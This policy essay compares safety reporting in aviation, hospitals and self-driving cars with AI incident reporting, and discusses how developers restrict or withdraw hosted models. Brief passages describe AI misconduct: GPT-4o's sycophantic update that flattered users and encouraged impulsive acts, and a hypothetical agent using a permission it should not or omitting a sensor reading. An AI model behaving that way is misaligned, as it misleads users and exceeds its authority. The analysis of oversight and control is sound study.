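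A change in the number of reports doesn't show whether flying has become safer. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet that year, so the fall isn't evidence of better safety practices. When reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a programme for business aviation, declined in 2025, the foundation suggested that flying might have become safer or that fewer people were taking part, according to AIN (2025). A year later, ACSF (2026) concluded that its data could show where risk was concentrated but not how much the risk had changed.

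Recent accident figures are also noisy. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counted 15 fatal airliner accidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but deaths on board rose from 268 to 420. Near-misses are more common, but their total can hide changes in the most serious ones. *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* (Ryan, 2026) reports that US runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission, fell slightly in 2025, while the most serious ones rose by 44%.

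The best evidence for ASRS is therefore the individual hazards that people found and fixed. I doubt anyone promoting a similar scheme for AI could promise a particular reduction in accidents.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was landing on runway 33, and the helicopter was following a route along the Potomac River that crossed beneath the approach. A helicopter flying at the recommended maximum altitude of 200 feet over the river's eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

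Plenty of evidence of the danger already existed. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the board chair's testimony to Congress, reproduces the report's analysis.

| Source | Period | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 520 reports about the airport, on all kinds of safety concern |
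| Automatic risk-detection system | October 2021 to December 2024 | An average of 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically |
| Radar data for two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet |

The automatic system's monthly average matches the total of 15,214 "close-proximity events" that the NTSB had announced in March 2025. Most of these were not hair's-breadth escapes. In 85 of them the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, according to KBIA (2025), a public radio station. (The match with the number of pilots' reports is a coincidence.)

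People did not report most of these encounters. Homendy told FlightGlobal in March 2025 that the data came from a voluntary reporting system, but the final report describes software that flags risky encounters automatically. Pilots' reports averaged only about 18 a year, so an official who relied on them alone would have badly underestimated how often helicopters and aeroplanes came close.

The automatic data didn't help either, because the FAA used it poorly. Between June 2022 and May 2025 the system produced 874 preliminary reports for the area, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and didn't usually look for voluntary reports of the same event.

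Others who might have acted lacked the information. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, could not see the FAA's proximity data. The Army did not take part in the main programme for sharing safety data, and its brigade safety manager knew of no reports of near midair collisions from its own pilots. Helicopter crews often did not know that they had set off a collision alarm in an airliner. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out, which suggests that telling people would have helped.

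The airport's controllers did understand the danger. After a 2013 near-collision in the same area, their working group proposed moving or removing that stretch of the route, and repeated the recommendation in later years. Members recalled getting little explanation of why their managers did not adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

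The FAA's own procedures required an annual review of helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of any review for this chart. Controllers said they felt comfortable filing reports, yet some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. One safety specialist would speak to investigators only after retiring. Promising not to punish people for filing reports is evidently not enough if managers can punish them in other ways.

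The final report came out on 17 February 2026, as Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) reported, less than three weeks past the 12-month target. Although the investigation did not assign blame, the NTSB determined that the probable cause included the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review routes and data regularly, and its failure to act on recommendations.

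The board recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of them and promptly notify everyone involved. Progress has been incomplete. Daleo (2026), in *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National*, reported in November that a National Academies review had found that hazardous gaps persisted. According to AIN's *Task Group* (2026), one gap was an unresolved conflict over the altitude requirements for helicopter routes.

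### Boeing and the limits of a manufacturer's account

With the Boeing 737 MAX, the regulator lacked information that the manufacturer had, whereas officials in the Washington case had the information and failed to act. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

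In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the MCAS software. As a result, the FAA left MCAS out of a key document on pilot training, and it was also missing from airlines' manuals and training materials. Voluntary reporting is a weak defence against such deception, since pilots can't easily identify a fault in software they have never heard of.

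The investigation was also too slow to prevent the second crash, which came less than five months after the first. Indonesian investigators did not publish their final report on the first crash until October 2019. Someone has to be able to act on preliminary findings, and for an AI model with millions of users, even 30 days could be a long time.

A related weakness of the party system is that a company can withhold evidence from investigators. When the NTSB investigated the 1996 explosion of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, Boeing told the board it had no studies proving or disproving the theory that fuel vapour had ignited in the centre tank. It later emerged that Boeing had withheld a study of vapour combustion in military 747s. Arnolt Center's *Fly By* raises similar doubts about the board's reliance on outside help, using the case of a 737 MAX 9 that made an emergency landing in Portland,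 Oregon.

The board does criticise parties to its investigations. Its report on the MAX 9 faulted the FAA's "ineffective compliance enforcement surveillance", according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*, and the board also blamed the FAA for the Washington collision. However, Homendy testified that the FAA repeatedly failed to provide information the NTSB had requested, even after agreeing to do so.

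### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Aviation reporting works partly because airlines fly the same types of aircraft through the same airspace, so a confusing chart that nearly misleads one crew could mislead another. Customers of a hosted AI model have even more in common. If the water company's agent uses a permission it shouldn't, forty other companies using the same model may have the same problem, and the developer may be able to correct it for all of them in a day.

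The similarity is weaker between models from different developers, which differ in ways that outsiders can't inspect. Models also change much faster than aircraft, so a report may describe a version that nobody uses any more. A correction may never reach many copies of an open-weight model.

Flights are also easy to count. The NTSB could compare the 15,214 encounters with 944,179 commercial operations at the airport, which gives about 16 encounters per 1,000 operations. AI has no equally natural unit, because a conversation might last a minute while an agent might work for days and take thousands of actions. Developers could count actions or hours of use, but they would need to agree on a common measure and share the figures with regulators.

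Investigators of aircraft accidents can often compare independent records. In the Washington accident, the tower controller said the jet was "circling" to runway 33, but the helicopter's cockpit recorder showed that the word never reached the crew. Someone in the helicopter later pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, partly blocking an instruction to pass behind the jet. After an AI incident, the developer may hold most of the useful logs. An investigator without the power to demand them would have to rely on the developer's account, with the problems that the Boeing case illustrates.

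Rival airlines have a common interest in safety, since a crash can put people off flying with any of them. AI companies share some of this interest, and the Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share certain information. But details of a near-miss could reveal an unreleased capability or a training method that competitors would want. Aviation's history shows the risk of relying on goodwill, even where interests align. Before a TWA aircraft hit a mountain, United had warned only its own pilots of the danger, because there was no system for sharing what it knew with other airlines.

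The immunity would need more adaptation for AI. It is valuable to pilots because the FAA licenses them and could otherwise suspend them. The engineer who caught the water company's chlorine error has no AI licence to lose, and would probably worry more about being sacked or sued. Safe harbour proposals for AI therefore have to cover employers, courts and regulators, whereas the ASRS immunity mainly had to restrain the FAA.

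AI also has no equivalent of the FAA to receive the alerts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that reports uncover. A drinking-water regulator could respond to the chlorine error, for instance, but it couldn't do much about a fault in the underlying model.

Chatzipanagiotis argues for bringing aviation principles into the EU AI Act. The Act already requires providers to report serious incidents, so aviation's most useful additions would probably be protection for individual reporters, a channel for reporting near-misses, and investigators independent of both the regulator and the developer. The Washington collision suggests that whoever receives a warning should also have to answer it, and give reasons if they reject it.

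The comparison with aviation is weakest for deliberate misuse. ASRS depends on people who made honest mistakes and want to avoid repeating them, and its protections exclude crimes and intentional violations. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers won't report it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found a similar limit when it reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Most had commercial foundations, but they were ready only when the organisation running the model cooperated and its users had low or medium capabilities. For misuse, governments will have to depend more on reports from developers and victims, and on investigators who can work without the culprit's help.

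## Incident reporting in hospitals and for self-driving cars

Hospitals took up incident reporting partly because it seemed to work in aviation. Underreporting is easier to measure in hospitals, because researchers can check a sample of patients' medical records for things that went wrong and see how many the staff reported. Staff usually reported a tenth or less. Crash reporting for self-driving cars is newer. In its hardest test so far, a company reported a crash on time but left out the worst part.

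### England's national system

For about two decades, health services in England reported safety incidents to the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS). They had to report severe harm, and their inspector, the Care Quality Commission, advised them to report all other incidents too, including near-misses. Family doctors hardly used the system. *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?* cites 8,383 reports from general practice in the year to September 2017, or about one per practice. *Patient safety in primary care* cites an estimate of two to three safety incidents per 100 consultations, which would mean two or three a day in a practice with 100 daily consultations.

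The NHS closed its National Reporting and Learning System on 30 June 2024 and replaced it with the system described in NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events (LFPSE) service*. Staff can record harm, near-misses, future risks, poor outcomes whose cause isn't yet clear, and good care that others could learn from. Recording is voluntary unless it fulfils a separate legal duty, such as notifying the Care Quality Commission. NHS England passes the data on to the commission, so hospitals don't have to report the same event twice. About three-quarters of the reports to the older systems came from hospitals, so the new one has simple online forms for family doctors, dentists and pharmacies.

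Healthcare staff in England now record more than 2.5 million events a year, or nearly 7,000 a day. At NASA, two analysts read each aviation report, but England's system receives as many reports in a day and a half as NASA does in a month. NHS England is using machine learning to help analyse its reports. A reporting scheme for AI that covered every near-miss could easily receive too many reports for analysts to read each one.

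### What the reports missed

The best-known comparison of incident reports with patient records is by Sari and colleagues, published in the BMJ in 2007. It covered 1,006 admissions across eight specialties at one large English hospital between January and May 2004. Reviewers searched the patients' case notes in two stages for safety incidents, and the researchers checked the hospital's reporting system for incidents involving the same patients. The two methods together found 324 incidents.

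| Where the researchers found the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Case notes only | 270 | 83% |
| Staff reports only | 21 | 7% |
| Both | 33 | 10% |

Reporting was even less complete for incidents that harmed patients. The case notes showed 110 admissions in which at least one incident had harmed the patient, and the reporting system picked up six of them, or about 5%. Staff reported 17% of all incidents, so they did not report the serious ones more reliably than the rest.

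This study covered one hospital more than 20 years ago, and deciding from case notes whether something counts as an incident takes some judgement. But other studies have found much the same. A 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, concluded that voluntary reports capture about 4% of the harmful events found by a structured search of records. Classen and colleagues found that voluntary reporting missed 90%.

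Staff reports are also a skewed sample of harmful events. *Epidemiology of patient safety incidents in a long-term rehabilitative hospital in KwaZulu-Natal* notes that most of the harmful events staff report are falls, pressure ulcers and problems with drugs, which make up only 26% of the events reviewers find in case notes. Around 40% of the events in record reviews are related to surgery. A hospital that set its priorities from staff reports might do too little to prevent harm from surgery.

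Something similar will probably happen with AI. Somebody will notice if an agent deletes a company's customer database, but perhaps nobody will notice if a water company's agent leaves one unusual sensor reading out of its daily summary, even though that omission could matter more.

Sari's team suggested that health services consider routinely reviewing samples of patient records instead of relying on reports alone, according to the University of York, where two of the four researchers worked. Developers of hosted AI models are better placed to do this than hospitals, because their logs can record everything an agent did. They could check a random sample each month and estimate how many incidents their reporting channel had missed. Customers' privacy and the cost of having skilled people read the logs would limit this, but even a small sample would be informative if the channel is missing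 95% of the harm.

### Has reporting made patients safer?

The usual argument for voluntary reporting is that near-misses reveal the causes of accidents. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (2025) adds that witnesses can describe the conditions of an incident in a way nobody else can. Both arguments are plausible, but they only imply that reports contain useful information, which somebody still has to use.

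Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* They found some evidence that hospitals changed their procedures because of reports, but little evidence that patient outcomes improved. Reporting may still help, since a modest benefit would be hard to detect when serious harm is fairly rare in any one ward and hospitals change many things at once. The result is still disappointing given how much effort hospitals have put into reporting.

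More recent work suggests why the benefits might be small. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (2025) cites a study in which only 3% of processed reports included a written recommendation for preventing a repeat of the incident. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (2025) found that fear of punishment was a major deterrent to reporting, and that a lack of feedback discouraged staff further.

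A regulator also cannot safely use the number of reports to judge a hospital. Regulators in England did use NRLS data this way, so Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) tested the practice in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* and found no significant association between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate. A high rate might mean that a hospital is dangerous or that its staff report incidents honestly. A regulator that treated it as a bad sign would also give hospitals a reason to report less.

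*Incident reporting and patient safety*, a BMJ editorial that accompanied Sari's study, argued that the value of incident reporting systems depends entirely on what people want from them. This seems right, because reports are poor at measuring the amount of harm, but one good report can reveal a hazard that nobody had thought of. For AI, this is an argument for hiring analysts before widening the duty to report.

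### The US standing order on crashes

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports under a standing order. The order applies to companies the agency names, including carmakers, software developers and robotaxi operators, but not to individual drivers. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed but requires the driver to pay attention throughout. A company must report a crash if it was serious enough and the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand.

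The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and relaxed several requirements.

| Type of crash | Deadline before | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or the crash involves a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | One day, with an update at ten days | Five days |
| An air bag deploys | Five days | Five days |
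| A vehicle needs towing | Five days | Five days for automated driving; no duty for Level 2 |
| Less serious crashes with automated driving | Monthly | Monthly, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

Companies also no longer have to confirm each month that they have nothing to report, and usually only one company has to report each crash. Failing to report fully, truthfully and on time can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

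NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often didn't begin its own follow-up for several days. Most companies also contacted it directly about the most noteworthy crashes. NHTSA estimates that reporting now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. It is reasonable to relax a deadline if nobody will read the reports for several days, but an AI regulator that expected to help contain an incident would need both a short deadline and someone on duty.

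A more serious weakness is that the reporting deadline runs only from when the company has "notice" of a crash. The order defines notice broadly, so a news story or a lawsuit counts even if the company hasn't verified it. But the company still has to hear about the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other a month later, when federal investigators called. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the collection to detect crashes.

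The rule therefore burdens companies more if they monitor their products well. Consumer Reports proposes that any manufacturer technically able to monitor its vehicles have a duty to identify crashes. AI laws could have the same loophole if they count only incidents the developer knows about, since a developer can choose not to look for them.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

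More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The company contacted officials quickly, but on a video call with NHTSA that morning, its staff described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but the part with the dragging did not play.

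Cruise filed its one-day report that afternoon. The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but the report omitted the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it later told investigators that he hadn't known about the dragging. The company's deputy general counsel and communications director had to approve the draft. During the review, somebody softened "launching the pedestrian in front of the AV" to "deflecting", but nobody discussed whether to add the dragging. In its ten-day report, Cruise repeated this account and said there were no updates. It first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, after General Motors urged it to be more complete.

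By then NHTSA had already found the omission by watching the full video, which Cruise had sent it the day after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise's staff insisted that they had shown that department the full video too. The law firm thought they probably had, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the dragging. Nobody from Cruise told the officials about the dragging.

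The law firm's investigation had its own limits. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that General Motors was also the firm's client, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out those at General Motors.

Four authorities took action against Cruise:

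| Authority | Date | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500, the maximum: $7,500 for each of 15 days |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, and at least two years of additional reporting |
| US Attorney's Office | November 2024 | $500,000, and prosecution if Cruise breaks a three-year agreement |

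The fines come to about $2.1 million, which is not much for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permit was much worse for Cruise, which stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars, as Newsday reported. California's motor vehicle department could take away the permit within about three weeks because Cruise needed its permission to operate, whereas the first fine took more than eight months. An AI regulator that can only impose fines would have less power over companies, and the penalties in AI laws vary a lot.

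*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes a criminal charge over a false record. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for cooperating later, and nobody fined the company simply for telling the truth about a crash. This distinction is useful for AI because penalties for lying need not make a developer afraid to report.

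The case also shows the importance of evidence other than the company's own account. NHTSA could compare Cruise's reports with a video, and without it the agency might have believed them for much longer. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be the raw logs. It would also help if someone who had looked at the logs wrote the report. Cruise left the writing to a paralegal who hadn't seen the video, when an engineer who had seen it would have been a better choice.

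### Equal reports, unequal mileage

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, warns readers not to take the crash counts at face value. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far these travel, so the agency can't adjust the counts for either. The page also warns that companies with better data links to their cars may report more crashes because they hear about more of them.

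Suppose two fleets each report 20 crashes in a year:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 20 | 20 |
| Miles driven | 2 million | 10 million |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 10 | 2 |
| Share of its crashes that the company learns about | 100% | 20% |
| Actual crashes | 20 | 100 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 10 | 10 |

The two fleets have the same crash rate. They reported the same number of crashes, and although Fleet B drove five times as far, its owner learns about only one crash in five. Comparing the raw counts gives the right result only by coincidence, and dividing them by mileage makes Fleet B look five times safer than it is. A regulator needs both the mileage and an estimate of how many crashes the reports miss, and the standing order provides neither.

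NHTSA did get the mileage from Cruise, but it asked for this basic information only after the company had broken the rules. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, part of the settlement, required Cruise to report every 90 days how many vehicles it had operated and how many miles they had travelled, broken down by postal district and by whether a safety driver was on board.

The closest AI equivalent of mileage is the amount of use, such as the number of conversations with a chatbot or actions an agent takes through other software. Developers could separate an agent's actions by what it has permission to do and whether a person approves each one, much as Cruise had to separate its miles. Otherwise, drafting an email would count the same as changing a chlorine dose, which can poison people.

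Developers rarely publish such figures, though they often announce how many people use their products each week. A count of users is like a count of licensed drivers, which doesn't show how far anyone drove. Detailed figures could show competitors which products are selling and to whom, and customers may not want outsiders to know how heavily they rely on an agent. Without an agreed measure, a company that published its own count would also invite misleading comparisons. A regulator could avoid most of these problems by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing only the rates. But developers of open-weight models don't have these figures to report.

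## Restricting or withdrawing a model that its developer still hosts

A report about a dangerous model helps only if someone can then restrict the model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out how a developer could prepare to restrict a model it hosts. It borrows much of its method from cybersecurity. The phrase "deployment corrections" appeared in a bill in Congress in July 2026. By then there had been two prominent withdrawals. OpenAI undid an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and Anthropic took its two most advanced models offline in June 2026 because of a government order.

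O'Brien and colleagues expected pre-release tests to miss some dangers. Testers can't try every use of a general-purpose model, and a model can become more dangerous after release as users learn to get more out of it. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts customers can send per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Someone uses the agents to destabilise a small country, and the company finds out from journalists. It then brings back a limit for everyone except approved customers in areas such as emergency services.

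### From blocking a user to shutting down

The paper sorts the tools into five groups:

- User restrictions block particular people or groups. A developer can also keep an "allowlist" of customers who retain access when everyone else loses it.
- Frequency limits cap how many prompts people can send, how many requests the model can make to other software, or how many users it can have.
- Capability restrictions include filtering the model's output, shortening the text it can process at once, stopping customers from fine-tuning it and limiting how far it can act alone.
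- Use restrictions ban high-stakes applications, replace the general model with narrower versions, or cut it off from tools such as a web browser.
- Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting the power to its servers or destroying it. The developer can also keep it off the market until independent reviewers approve its return.

Developers can combine these measures. The water company's agent could keep reading its sensors but lose access to the chlorine controls, while agents that only draft emails continue unchanged. This flexibility matters because a company whose only option is shutdown will probably hesitate to act.

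A model becomes harder to shut down as it becomes established. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days because it produced false information. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model that had become part of many other products. Customers might switch to a competitor, and in some industries a sudden outage could cause deaths.

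### Preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery

The paper's cycle has four stages, adapted from US government guidance on computer security incidents, and most of the work comes before anything goes wrong. In the preparation stage, the developer identifies plausible dangers, sets thresholds for acting on them and writes a response plan that assigns roles. It trains staff on the plan and agrees with customers on a fallback if the model becomes unavailable, which could be an older model, ordinary software or a person. Its contracts should also allow for restrictions, so that a customer can't treat an emergency restriction as a breach.

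The plan has to specify who can decide to restrict or withdraw the model. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic action where a person would be too slow, such as blocking an output that explains how to design a new pathogen. For less predictable problems, they want people to be able to act even if the model hasn't crossed a threshold. They also suggest letting several people trigger a restriction. A company that reserved the decision for its chief executive would have trouble acting when that person was unreachable, for example on a holiday weekend. Toyota let any worker on the production line pull a cord to stop it, and Amazon gives customer-service staff a similar power over defective products.

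The developer monitors the released model through repeated tests, automated checks of prompts and outputs, outside researchers, users' complaints and the news. Too many false alarms will wear out the people who review them, so the developer has to keep adjusting the monitors. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a later paper that restates the toolkit, adds that the restrictions depend on continuous logging.

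In the execution stage, the developer judges how serious the incident is, alerts officials and other companies, applies the restriction and moves customers to their backups. During recovery, it repairs the model, tests the repair, restores service and works out what went wrong. If other companies' models are likely to have the same fault, outsiders need to be involved too.

The paper is much better on what a company could do than on why it would do it. It acknowledges that a cautious company risks its reputation and revenue, and may fall behind competitors who leave their models running. It suggests remedies that include industry standards, penalties and government mandates, but leaves open how to divide authority within a company. It excludes open models.

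### A dangerous answer on a Friday evening

Suppose an outside researcher discovers on a Friday evening that a hosted model reliably helps users make a dangerous pathogen if they phrase the request in a certain way. The logs show that three accounts have already received this help. There may be others, because nobody designed the monitors to look for this phrasing. The water company's agent runs on the same model, as do thousands of other products.

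The times below are rough guesses for a well-prepared developer.

| Tool | Speed | Side effects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the three accounts | Minutes | Almost none, unless one belongs to a legitimate researcher | Users the developer hasn't found, and the same three people with new accounts |
| Limit prompts per hour | Minutes | Slows heavy users, including agents that work all day | Anyone who needs only a few answers |
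| Filter outputs about pathogens | Hours for a crude filter, days for a good one | Blocks some biologists, doctors and students | Requests in other languages, in code or split into harmless-looking parts |
| Retrain the model to refuse | Days or weeks | May make it worse at ordinary biology | Knowledge that the model still has but no longer readily reveals |
| Ban biological uses | Hours to announce | Stops legitimate laboratories from using it | Anyone willing to lie about their purpose |
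| Keep only approved customers and give everyone else an older model | Hours, if the list and the older model are ready | Breaks products that need the newer model | Stolen or dishonest accounts on the list, and any similar fault in the older model |
| Shut the model down | Minutes to hours | Stops every product that has no backup | Answers people have already received, and any stolen copy of the weights |

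Blocking the three accounts is worth doing, but it would be reckless to stop there. In a similar example from O'Brien and colleagues, the developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps only safety-critical customers on the model and moves everyone else to the previous generation. This would give the developer time to build and test a filter without leaving the dangerous version open to the public. Testers would first have to check that the older model doesn't give the same help.

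The water company could lose its agent for the weekend. If the agent only writes daily summaries, an engineer can read the sensors instead, so the company has no strong claim to a place on the approved list. A hospital that uses the model to monitor patients might have a strong claim. The developer can't assess thousands of such claims on a Friday night, so it needs to make the list beforehand.

Limiting a model to approved customers may still be too risky. In another of the paper's scenarios, attackers keep finding ways around a developer's filters faster than the developer can fix them. The developer considers keeping the model available to approved customers but decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

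It makes sense to restrict a model widely at first if the danger could kill many people, and to relax the restrictions as the developer learns more. The developer can reasonably start with the narrowest restriction when the problem is rude or inaccurate output.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI had a much milder problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

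| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Rolled out the update |
| 27 April | Concluded from user feedback and internal signals that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 2 May | Published the post-mortem |

OpenAI had some warning before the release, when a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It went ahead because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, a decision it later called wrong. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, and it suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The company promised to let behavioural problems block future releases,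 even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

This is fairly good evidence that a rollback can work, since OpenAI published when it noticed the problem and when it acted, although the account is its own. OpenAI was sensible to issue new instructions first, because they reduced the harm while engineers prepared the slower, more complete correction.

It was also an easy case because the update was only a few days old and OpenAI had a previous version that people had been using happily. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether on launching GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it soon brought the model back for paying customers. Three days is also a tolerable time to take to notice flattery, but it would be far too long for the pathogen problem.

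### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter lets the department require one company to get a licence for particular exports without first writing a general rule. The letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence before transferring them to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees.

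Anthropic took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline the same day. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, as the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, explains. The order concerned foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no way to verify users' nationality in real time, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

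The public learned little about the reason for the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not released the order, which Anthropic said cited "national security authorities". Thomas and colleagues mention wider concerns in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

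The legal basis was also doubtful. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology. Lutnick had stretched it to cover people who use a model on someone else's servers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

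The department first let Anthropic release the models to specific trusted partners. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored general access the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards. But Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) says it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic would also cooperate with the government on an AI protocol.

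The episode shows that a company can take a leading hosted model away from everyone within a day. It also shows that a developer that hasn't prepared may have to cut off more users than necessary. O'Brien and colleagues had pointed out that a developer can only restrict a group of users if it can identify them. Anthropic couldn't, because it hadn't verified its customers' nationality. If it had, it could have kept many Americans connected, though they would have given up some privacy.

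It is much harder to tell whether the withdrawal prevented any harm, because officials didn't publish what danger they had in mind or what standard Anthropic had to meet. Other developers therefore couldn't learn much about how to avoid a similar order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and the worst version of a licensing regime.

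The government has since relied on less formal pressure. In June it asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported. In early August officials reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only. Two months later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who was allowed to see it. This uncertainty makes it hard for companies to prepare for an order, because they don't know what would lead to one.

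### Who would give the order?

Two bills in the House of Representatives and a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would give this power a clearer legal basis, but none of them is law.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
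| When a court is involved | After the order | After a final order | Before any order |
| Status | Introduced on 23 July 2026 | Introduced in July 2026 | Leaked on 16 October 2026, never introduced |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as H.R. 9917. The bill would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A supporter quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argues that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

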